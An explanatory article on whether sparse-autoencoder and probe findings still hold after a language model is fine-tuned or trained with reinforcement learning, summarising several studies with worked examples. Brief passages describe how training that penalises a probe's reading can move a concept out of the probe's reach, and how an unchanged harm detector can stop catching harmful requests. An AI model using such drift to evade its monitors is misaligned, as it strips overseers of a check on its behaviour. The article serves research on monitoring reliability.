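# Do interpretability findings survive later training? How optimisation pressure changes a model's internal representations

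## Sparse autoencoders, probes and the stages of training

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. A typical finding links a pattern of internal activity to a concept. For example, one pattern might appear when the text is in French, and another when a request is harmful. Researchers make these findings on a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the network's weights at one point in training. Developers then usually train the network further, to hold a conversation or solve programming tasks, which changes the weights that produced the pattern. Afterwards, the finding may still hold, or it may hold in some respects and fail in others.

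### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. The weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay the same from one text to the next. The activations are the numbers that the network computes for a particular text. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it:

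x(after) = x(before) + F(x(before))

Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this view. The residual stream is a natural place to read a model because all information that passes from an early layer to a later one goes through it.

Most reading methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. An activation is then roughly a sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present in the text. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The assumption does not hold everywhere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites work in which days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, though researchers still dispute how to interpret the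 circle.

A model's behaviour does not determine which direction represents a concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that applying any invertible linear transformation to all the word vectors, and its inverse to the weights that take them as input, produces a model that behaves identically but has entirely different directions. This does not show that ordinary training ever makes such a drastic change, but it does mean that unchanged behaviour does not prove that a model's internal representations are unchanged.

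A network may also store more concepts than it has neurons, which is called *superposition*. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if small deviations from a right angle are acceptable, the number of available directions grows exponentially with n. These deviations cause interference. When one concept is present, a reading along a neighbouring direction is slightly different from zero. Interference is rare and does little harm if most concepts are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were inactive 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition would explain why single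 neurons so often respond to several unrelated things.

Shi and colleagues analyse an even smaller case, in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A reader that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present. This happens with probability p², or once in 10,000 texts when p is 1%. The best linear reader explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A low score for a linear reader is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

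### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to read. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a longer list z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from z:

z = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, and a and b are fixed offsets. Each entry of z belongs to one *latent*, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. There are far more latents than dimensions. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used about 131,000 latents to analyse Google's Gemma 2 9B.

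The function σ decides which latents fire. The original choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and sets everything below it to zero. TopK keeps the k largest values for each activation, and BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch, so that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. Training then minimises

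‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, S penalises activity in z, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. ReLU versions usually penalise the sum of the entries of z. That has the drawback of rewarding small values as well as few values, and it forces researchers to hold the decoder directions at length one, because otherwise the SAE could shrink z and enlarge D without changing its output. JumpReLU versions penalise the number of active latents directly. TopK needs no penalty, since k already fixes the number.

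An invented model has two-dimensional activations and an SAE with three latents. Their directions are (1, 0) for "French", (0, 1) for "computer code" and (0.6, 0.8) for "legal text". The encoder uses the same directions, the offsets are zero, and every threshold is 1.7. A French sentence produces the activation (2.0, 0.3), whose dot products with the three directions are 2.0, 0.3 and 1.44. Only the first value passes the threshold, so z = (2.0, 0, 0), the rebuilt activation is (2.0, 0), and the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. TopK with k = 1 would give the same result. A bare ReLU would activate all three latents and return (2.86, 1.45), which is much worse. Lowering the ReLU's offsets by 1.7 would set the two unwanted latents to zero, but it would also reduce "French" from 2.0 to 0.3. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed JumpReLU to avoid this trade-off.

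Training an SAE doesn't produce labels for its latents. At this scale, another language model usually writes them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adopts a procedure in which a language model reads texts on which a latent fires, writes a description, and then uses that description to predict which unseen texts will make the latent fire. The share of correct predictions is the latent's interpretability score. An SAE and its labels together form a *feature map*.

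### How well a map fits

Three numbers describe the fit of an SAE in most of the literature.

- **L0** is the average number of latents active on a token. Lower means sparser.
- **Variance explained** compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always answering with the average activation. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than the average.
- **The rise in the model's loss** measures what the error costs the model. The researcher replaces the activation with the SAE's output in the middle of the computation, lets the model finish, and records how much worse it predicts the next token.

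Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called *loss recovered*, where 100% means no damage and 0% means as much damage as replacing the activation with zeros. This percentage can make large damage look small. If a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with zeros and 2.4 with the SAE, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss, but a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 would be a serious drop in performance for a language model.

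Good reconstruction does not guarantee good latents, and Karvonen and colleagues call the balance of sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient". *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested this on artificial activations whose true features were known. The SAE type that explained the most variance had poor latents, and the type with the best latents reconstructed poorly. As Chanin (2026) stresses in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the true features of a real language model are unknown, and every score of its SAE's latent quality is therefore a proxy.

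Some of these proxies are also noisy. Chanin ran a standard benchmark five times on a single unchanged SAE. The interpretability score averaged 0.839, and a difference between two single runs would have to be about 0.016 to be meaningful. Another score, which measures how selectively removing 50 latents damages a classifier, varied by 23% of its average. Anyone who compares an old SAE's scores before and after further training needs these margins to tell real change from noise.

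Labels are also imperfect from the start. Karvonen and colleagues describe a failure called absorption, in which a latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of the right words but miss an arbitrary 5% because more specific latents fire on those words instead. Such a gap in a later model is evidence of change only if someone checked the earlier model and did not find it there.

### Probes

When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, they can skip the dictionary and fit a *probe*, a small classifier that detects the concept in activations. A linear probe computes w·x + c, a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, where w and c are learned from labelled examples. A simpler method, the *difference of means*, subtracts the average activation over texts without the concept from the average over texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

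A difference of means and a probe can give different directions for the same concept. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a Goodfire study, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain that a difference of means estimates the direction along which activations change with the concept, provided that other factors are controlled, whereas training a probe may produce a different direction because that direction detects the concept more accurately. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is c + s and the second is s, where c is the concept and s is something unrelated that varies from text to text. The difference of means points along the first coordinate. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels s and leaves only c. If further training stops the second coordinate from tracking s, the concept still moves activations along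 the same direction, but the old probe no longer cancels s and becomes less accurate.

The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six pairs of a harmful and a harmless request are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

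A high AUROC shows that a probe can read a concept from a model's activations, but not that the model uses the concept. Shi and colleagues note that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random weights. They also report an experiment in which switching off a neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. To find out whether a model relies on a concept, researchers have to intervene. One way is *steering*, in which they add a multiple of the concept's direction to the activations and observe how the output changes.

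### The stages of training and two kinds of pressure

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a *base model*. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues this training on a much smaller set of example answers, such as well-written replies to users. *Preference optimisation* trains the model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the probabilities the model gave them before this stage began. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks whether code runs.

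Every training objective exerts *optimisation pressure*, a push on the weights and through them on the activations. In most training, the effect of this pressure on a feature map is *incidental*. The objective measures only the outputs, and representations change as a side effect wherever that reduces the error. If two internal arrangements reduce the error equally well, the objective does not favour the one a researcher has mapped. There is still reason to expect the changes to be modest, because fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining, and several studies have proposed that it mostly shifts and repurposes abilities the base model already had. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which compares a base model with its chat version using crosscoders (SAEs trained jointly on two models), says that conclusive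 evidence for this proposal is still lacking.

Pressure is *targeted* when the objective itself contains a score computed from the model's internals. Fel and colleagues write the general form as

L(θ) = R(θ) + λω(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, R is the ordinary task objective, ω is a penalty that a probe or a similar reader supplies, and λ sets its strength. A developer might add such a penalty to discourage harmful output that a probe can recognise. The penalty may also concern what the model relies on. A model that screens job applications could go on representing an applicant's gender, for example, while training penalises any influence of that direction on the decision. In either case the reader of the model faces a difficulty that incidental pressure does not create, since any change that lowers the reading lowers the loss, including a change that moves the concept out of the probe's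 reach.

### What it means for a finding to survive

"The feature survived fine-tuning" can mean at least five things, each with its own test.

| What survives | How to test it on the later model |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Pass new activations through the old SAE and compare its error with the error on the earlier snapshot |
| Firing pattern | Run the same texts through both snapshots and compare where the latent is active |
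| Label | Use the old description to predict which new texts make the latent fire |
| Steering effect | Add the latent's direction to the activations and compare the change in output |
| Detector | Apply the old probe or latent to labelled examples and compute its accuracy |

The invented SAE from above shows that the first of these can be a poor guide to the others. Suppose that further training moves French from the direction (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), so that a French sentence now produces (1.2, 1.6). The three readings are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Only "legal text" passes the threshold, and it rebuilds the activation exactly. The squared reconstruction error falls from 0.09 to zero, even though the "French" latent no longer fires on French and the "legal text" label is wrong. Suppose instead that French keeps its original direction and training adds something new along the second coordinate, so that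 the sentence produces (2.0, −1.5). "French" still reads 2.0, the other two latents stay inactive, and any detector built on "French" works as before. But the squared error is now 2.25, which is 25 times the original 0.09.

A latent's firing pattern can also stop matching its label, because a fine-tuned model usually processes new kinds of text. The latent may fire on exactly the same web pages as before, but also on a lot of chat formatting that nobody considered when writing the label.

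The effect of steering depends on the layers after the one being steered, while everything else in the table depends only on the layers up to that point. If fine-tuning changes only the layers after layer 12, the layer 12 activations for any given text are identical in both snapshots, and so are the SAE's reconstruction error, its firing patterns and the output of every probe at that layer. But the later layers may respond differently to the "French" direction, so steering along it may have a different effect or none.

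Whether a detector still works after further training depends largely on how much a researcher may adjust it. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, from reusing the original probe unchanged to reading the text with a different model. An unchanged probe can keep the same AUROC yet miss harmful requests it used to catch. If training halves all five scores in the AUROC example, their order stays the same and the AUROC is still 0.83, but an alarm threshold of 0.55, which used to catch two of the three harmful requests, now catches none.

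## How well an old sparse autoencoder fits a model after more training

A researcher with an SAE for an earlier snapshot can either train a second SAE on the later model and look for latents that both SAEs contain, or pass the later model's activations through the old SAE. Two SAEs differ even when they are trained on the same model, so a mismatch between them does not by itself show that the model has changed.

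### Two SAEs of the same unchanged model

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which SAE training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in several layers of three language models. ReLU SAEs shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at equal sparsity. They concluded that researchers should treat a dictionary as one useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features a model uses.

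Counting shared latents requires a rule for when two latents are the same. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) count two latents as a match when the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. In the invented two-dimensional SAE from the previous section, "computer code" and "legal text" would match, since their cosine is 0.8. The rule is much stricter in a real model. The activations of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, have 768 dimensions, and the cosine of two random directions there is usually within a few hundredths of zero, so they would almost never match. The researchers also tried pairing each latent with at most one partner, which gave almost the same matches.

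Their main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. They called a latent *stable* if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs and *unstable* if it had one in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The average latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, so a researcher who trained one more SAE on exactly the same model should expect roughly 4,100 of an existing SAE's 16,384 latents to have no match in the new one.

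These shares depend on the SAE's settings. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80, the unstable share rose from 5% to 12% and the stable share fell from 62% to 50%. A ReLU SAE with about 62 active latents per token had almost no unstable latents, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at k = 64. Dictionary size also mattered, but the direction of its effect varied, as these results from four of the tested layers show.

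| Model and layer | 16,384 latents: unstable / stable | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% / 33.9% | 16.1% / 35.6% | 8.8% / 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% / 48.4% | 3.5% / 47.0% | 4.0% / 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% / 51.3% | 9.6% / 56.9% | 46.8% / 31.6% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% / 68.1% | 0.8% / 62.9% | 2.0% / 50.9% |

A larger dictionary made the latents in an early layer of GPT-2 more stable, but nearly half the latents in the largest Pythia dictionary were unstable. A figure such as "30% shared" therefore applies only to the SAE design and layer it was measured on, and a researcher can't use it as the baseline for a different design or layer.

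Training the SAE for longer improves stability up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8%. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used three seeds on the much smaller Pythia-70m and found that stability rose steeply early in training. They set aside latents that reappeared under one of the other two seeds but not both. Of the rest, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. The choice of k again made a large difference. After a billion tokens, 64% of all latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3.4% at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

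Both groups fed the training texts to every SAE in the same order. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. Someone who trains a new SAE on a fine-tuned model may well use different texts or a different order. Agreement could then be lower than these figures, even if the fine-tuning changed nothing.

### What the unstable latents have in common

A latent that does not reappear may be noise, or the second SAE may represent the same part of activation space with different directions. Suppose one SAE has three latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine between latents from the two SAEs is 2/3, so the 0.7 rule gives no matches. Yet the latents within each set are at right angles to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

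Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens in GPT-2. They computed the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents and found that these directions accurately described another SAE's unstable latents, even though the individual latents had no counterparts. They then built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

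The artificial case shows that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model. The shared region in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full 768 (between 450 and 500 dimensions), compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Little can therefore be inferred about what a lost latent detected from its membership in this region.

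Unstable latents tend to be less important than stable ones, which helps researchers detect real change. In GPT-2, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing a set of unstable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The automatic labels of unstable latents used "substring" more often (39%, compared with 11% for stable latents) and "phrase" less often (4%, compared with 32%). If a latent for words that begin with "Tro" is missing from a new dictionary, the seed is a likely cause. Losing a frequent latent for a grammatical construction is better evidence that the model changed, though not conclusive.

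Training dozens of SAEs to find out which latents are stable takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues instead predicted stability from six statistics of a single SAE, with an AUROC of 0.869. The best single statistic, how close a latent's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, gave 0.816 on its own. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often across seeds, although the researchers had expected them to vary more. To check whether these latents were simply matching whatever was nearby, they compared when the matched latents fired. The median correlation across tokens was 0.90, whereas second-best matches had correlations close to zero. Fitting the predictor requires examples from several seeds, but once fitted, it worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a predictor fitted on GPT-2 itself.

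If a latent appears in an SAE trained on one snapshot but not in an SAE trained separately on another, that doesn't prove the model changed, because the SAEs' random seeds could also explain the difference. Researchers would first have to train several SAEs on the earlier snapshot and check that the latent is stable there. If it appears in nearly all of them and in none of several SAEs trained on the later snapshot, the seed is no longer a plausible explanation.

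### Base models and their chat versions

Applying the old SAE unchanged to the later model avoids this problem, because every latent keeps its number and direction. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also keeps latents comparable across checkpoints, but it does so by training one TopK SAE on pooled activations from a base model and all its later reinforcement-learning checkpoints, then freezing it. Because the training data included activations from the later checkpoints, the SAE's fit doesn't show whether one trained only on the base model would have kept working.

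A 2024 study tested how well SAEs transfer between base and chat models. The researchers used Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, each paired with its chat version. For each pair, they trained one SAE on a middle layer of the base model's residual stream and another on the same layer of the chat model, using the same general text collection for both. They then applied each SAE to the other model in its pair and measured L0, variance explained and the rise in loss on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens.

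For Mistral and Qwen, the base SAE worked almost as well on the chat model as the SAE trained on that model. When the researchers inserted each SAE into Mistral's chat model, the loss was nearly identical, although the base SAE needed more active latents. Comparing the losses directly also avoids relying on the loss-recovered percentage, which makes SAEs look better than they are.

These results exclude outliers, a small group of activations whose vectors are unusually long. SAEs from one model reconstructed the other model's outliers very badly. Outliers made up less than 1% of activations, but the errors spread through the later layers and distorted the average scores, so the researchers removed outliers from most comparisons. In Mistral's chat version, 53% of outliers belonged to the marker that opens a text and 46% to newlines. In Qwen's base model, all outliers were opening markers.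 In its chat version, outliers were about three times as common, and most were other tokens within the first ten positions. Chat training therefore changed how Qwen represents the beginning of a text, which a test that ignores outliers would not detect.

The researchers also tested Mistral on about 50 instructions and the chat model's answers to them. Both SAEs reconstructed these activations less accurately than activations from ordinary text. The base SAE still did about as well as the chat SAE, so the new kind of text seems to have hurt reconstruction more than the change in weights did. A researcher who tested only the old SAE, on web pages before training and on conversations afterwards, could easily mistake the effect of the text for drift.

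The exception was Gemma v1 2B, where SAEs did not transfer between the base and chat versions. The researchers found that the weights of these versions differed far more than is usual for a fine-tuned model. Whether an SAE transfers therefore seems to depend on how much the later training changed the weights, which can't be inferred from the name of the training stage.

A short repair solved the outlier problem for Mistral. The researchers trained the base SAE on the chat model's activations for another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for the new chat SAE. The repaired SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as the new one, with no outliers removed, and used fewer active latents per token. The repair used texts from the same general collection as before, so the result does not establish how well a repaired SAE works on conversations. The researchers also did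 not check whether its latents remained as interpretable as those of the new SAE.

### Fine-tuning on code and mathematics

A later course project extended the test to models trained for a specific subject. It compared Gemma 2B with a version fine-tuned on Python code, and Mistral-7B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics problems, using an unchanged SAE from each base model. The texts came from each SAE's training dataset, so the project measured how the models' processing of general text had changed and did not test the SAEs on new code or mathematics.

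The Mistral SAE raised the loss by almost the same amount in the mathematics model as in the base model, but the Gemma SAE could no longer reconstruct the Python model's activations properly. The project also took a sample of latents, excluding those that fire very often or hardly ever, and correlated each one's activity on the same tokens before and after the further training. The average correlation was 0.958 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma.

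A much simpler measurement was consistent with these results. Before using the SAEs, the researchers compared the activations of the two models in each pair on the same tokens. The average cosine was 0.965 for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma. If two activations have equal length, a cosine of 0.965 means that the squared distance between them is about 7% of the squared length of either one. At 0.669 it is about 66%. An SAE trained on the original activations is very unlikely to reconstruct vectors that have moved so far. Two model pairs are not enough to set a threshold, but the comparison is an easy first check because it needs only a few thousand tokens and no new SAE.

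One commenter on the project, a former Google employee, guessed that Gemma behaved so differently because Google had trained the small Gemma models by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and might have used different teachers for the base and chat versions. The chat version would then be related to the base version but not a lightly modified copy of it. The project's researchers pointed out that the Python model was fine-tuned from the chat version, and that SAEs had already failed to transfer between the base and chat versions, so most of the distance probably arose before the Python training. The former Google employee also thought Mistral's high cosine similarity indicated small, targeted changes, which fits the good transfer.

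Even in the Gemma pair, about 10% of the sampled latents had a correlation above 0.8 between the two models. The researchers were unsure whether this was more than noise, and they did not read the texts on which these latents fired. They also withdrew an encouraging result, in which the latents' directions appeared to favour almost the same output words in both models, with an average similarity of 0.952. The calculation used the same latent directions for both models, so the high score mainly meant that the final matrix, which turns activations into word scores, had hardly changed, and it did not show that the concepts had kept their directions.

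*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* offers a related comparison in which the weights changed without any training.

In this 2025 paper, researchers pruned Google's Gemma-2-2B by setting a share of its weights to zero, then compared the original SAE with one trained from scratch on the pruned model. The original SAE explained 87% of the variance on the residual stream and the new one 88%, but on the output of the feedforward networks they explained 63% and 75%. An old SAE may therefore keep its fit in one part of a model and lose much of it in another. Pruning is meant to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it, so these figures cannot replace a test after further training.

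### Before and after reinforcement learning

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose *SAEPO*, a reinforcement learning method that relies on an SAE. A program checks whether each answer is correct. Standard methods then give every token in an answer the same credit, while SAEPO gives extra credit to tokens whose active latents resemble those in correct answers more than those in incorrect ones. The SAE stays frozen, so the method works as intended only if the SAE continues to fit the model during training.

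The researchers used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, and an SAE they had trained on its layer 21 with educational web text. The SAE had 65,536 latents, of which about eight were active on an average token. They ran the same mathematics and code answers through the model before and after reinforcement learning, so any difference in the SAE's output came from the change in the model's weights. They measured the cosine similarity between each activation and its reconstruction, and counted how many of the 1,000 most frequently active latents were still in the top 1,000 after training. They combined their method with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and GSPO.

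| Texts | Model | Reconstruction cosine | Overlap of the 1,000 most frequent latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Base | 0.957 | 100% |
| Mathematics | After SAEPO with GRPO | 0.932 | 94.3% |
| Mathematics | After SAEPO with GSPO | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code | Base | 0.952 | 100% |
| Code | After SAEPO with GRPO | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| Code | After SAEPO with GSPO | 0.949 | 97.1% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the SAE is robust to this training. Most of the common latents stayed common, and the SAE's reconstructions still pointed in roughly the right direction. The model did learn during the training. With GRPO, its accuracy on the training problems rose from 16% after one hour to 29% near the end.

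The change in the cosine is larger than it looks, though, because a cosine of c leaves a share of about 1 − c² of an activation's squared length outside the direction of its reconstruction. On mathematics with GRPO, this share grew from about 8.4% to 13.1%, an increase of more than half. On code it grew from 9.4% to 10.7%. These figures are approximations from average cosines, but they suggest that the SAE missed noticeably more on mathematics after the training.

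A reconstruction can also be poor despite a high cosine, because cosine similarity does not subtract the average activation. Suppose every activation has a common part of length 3 and a perpendicular part of length 1 that varies from token to token. An SAE that always returned the common part would have a cosine of 3/√10, or 0.949, while explaining none of the variance. There is no reason to think the Qwen SAE is this bad, but variance explained would have been a stricter measure.

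The overlap figure also covers only the top 1,000 of 65,536 latents, or 1.5% of the dictionary. Some of the 57 latents that left the top 1,000 on mathematics may have slipped from just above the boundary to just below it. Other latents may have kept their frequency while firing on different tokens, which the overlap figure would not show.

The training was also a mild test. It lasted 250 steps, about six hours on a single graphics processor, and a penalty kept the model's outputs close to the base model's. Zhao and colleagues trained two larger models for 1,000 steps, each with the same total number of answers, but their before-and-after comparison covers only the 1.7-billion-parameter model. That model's SAE also fit best, with a reconstruction cosine of 0.960 on mathematics answers, compared with 0.799 for the SAE of Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.847 for that of OLMo-3-7B.

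Both trained models in the comparison had also received credit computed from the same SAE. The training never differentiated through the SAE, but it favoured tokens with particular latents, which might have helped keep those latents in use or distorted them. A comparison with a model trained with plain GRPO would have separated the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the SAE's credit. None of the tests described here covers a long run of reinforcement learning, so they don't show how well an old SAE fits a model after one.

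### Why a good fit does not confirm the labels

In the previous section's invented example, an old SAE's reconstruction became perfect just as its "French" latent stopped firing on French. Experiments with deliberately poor SAEs show that fit and meaning can be weakly connected in practice too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares normal SAEs with ones in which the researchers froze part of the network at random values and trained the rest. The partly frozen SAEs matched the normal ones on the model's loss. If the loss can be the same for learned and random directions, we can't use it to confirm that an old latent has kept its meaning.

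Variance explained distinguished the SAEs more clearly in that comparison. For one SAE type, it was 0.805 with full training and 0.268 when the decoder directions were random and frozen. Yet a classifier that read only the best latent for a concept was correct 77% of the time with the fully trained SAE and 71% with the frozen one. Researchers checking whether an old SAE still fits should therefore report variance explained alongside the loss, but should not treat either as a test of whether the latents' labels are correct.

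A high score for a label means that it still predicts an old latent's activity. As with an accurate probe, this does not establish that the later model uses the latent. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatic labelling could still produce descriptions that predicted well when latents would fire, but the share of stable latents collapsed.

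Averages also hide changes in rare latents. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 10,000 and accounts for half the variance on those tokens. If further training moves its concept to a direction that the SAE does not contain, variance explained falls by about 0.00005, assuming that all tokens vary equally, which is too little to notice in an overall score. But a latent for requests to build a weapon might be this rare, and it may be the reason someone trained the SAE. To find out whether it survived, the researcher has to select texts that contain the concept and check that latent on them in both snapshots.

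## How features change in use and meaning during fine-tuning

Even when an SAE trained before fine-tuning can still reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations, it may use different latents to do so. A researcher who compares only the activations may then conclude that fine-tuning changed very little, even though comparing the latents would show large differences.

### Why latents can change when activations barely do

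Suppose fine-tuning moves an activation from (10, 0) to (10, 2). Its length grows from 10 to about 10.2, so the cosine between the old and new activations is about 10/10.2, or 0.98. A latent with a threshold of 1 and encoder weights (0.15, −1) has an encoder direction almost exactly opposite to this change. Its reading falls from 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, above the threshold, to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it switches off. A second latent with encoder weights (0, 1) goes from 0 to 2 and switches on.

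A random change of the same length would do much less. Activations in Google's Gemma 3 1B have 1,152 dimensions, and a random change of length 2 typically shifts the reading along any one direction by about 2/√1152, or 0.06, so a latent at 1.5 would stay on. Latents switch on or off if the change lines up with their encoder directions or if they were already close to their thresholds.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured how far activations and latents diverge. Chopra, an independent researcher, started from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B and used Google's published SAEs for that version, keeping them frozen. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the model, each on one task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school mathematics problems, refusing harmful requests, or writing tool calls in a fixed format. The first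 three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, but tool calling had only 50. Chopra then compared the original and fine-tuned models on the same held-out texts. Each cell in this table gives the average cosine between the models' activations, followed by the average cosine between their latents in the largest SAE, which has 262,144 latents.

| Training task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
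| Sentence pairs | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

The latents changed much more than the activations in every case, and most of all in layer 22. Much of the change came early, with the latent cosine in layer 22 down to 0.740 after 400 examples of the sentence task. The activation cosine is a poor predictor of the latent cosine. In layer 22, training on tool calling changed the activations slightly more than training on refusals did, but it changed the latents far less.

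Part of the gap may arise because the cosine includes the component that all activations share. As an invented example, if that component made up 90% of an activation's squared length and fine-tuning left it unchanged, an overall cosine of 0.96 would mean a cosine of only 0.6 in the remaining 10%. Chopra's SAEs subtract a fixed offset before encoding, so their latents may mostly describe this remaining part. Chopra did not report the cosine after subtracting the average activation, so we can't tell how much the shared component matters. Chopra also did not compare the results with random changes of the same size, so we can't tell how many latents switched only because they were near their thresholds.

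### What can change about a latent

A low latent cosine does not tell a researcher what happened to any particular latent. Suppose an SAE has a latent labelled "end of a reasoning step", which fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens in the earlier model. Researchers run the same 10,000 tokens through the fine-tuned model, and any of these might happen:

- The latent fires on 300 tokens, all at the end of a step. It fires more often, but its label is still correct.
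- The latent fires on 100 tokens again, but 90 of them are now in greetings. Its firing rate is the same and its label is mostly wrong.
- The latent fires on exactly the same 100 tokens, but the later layers respond to it differently. Adding its direction to an activation used to raise the chance of a line break from 5% to 20%, and now raises it only to 6%.

Comparing firing rates on the same texts would detect the extra firing, and comparing average activations would also detect a latent that fires more strongly. Neither would detect the move to greetings. To detect the move, researchers have to compare the latent's activity token by token, then read the texts where it newly fires or check whether the old label still predicts where it fires. To detect the weaker effect on line breaks, they have to add the same amount of the same direction in both models, on the same texts, and compare how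 the outputs change.

A change in behaviour is not enough to show that a latent's effect has changed. A latent that fires three times as often can produce many more line breaks even if each firing has the same effect as before.

### Old latents on new inputs

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning gives a model new abilities mostly by changing when its existing features activate. On their account, the base model's feature space stays relevant after fine-tuning, while the distribution of feature activations shifts. They propose this as an alternative to the explanation in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, the 2024 study of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma described in the previous section. That study interpreted good transfer as a sign that the two models' residual streams are very similar.

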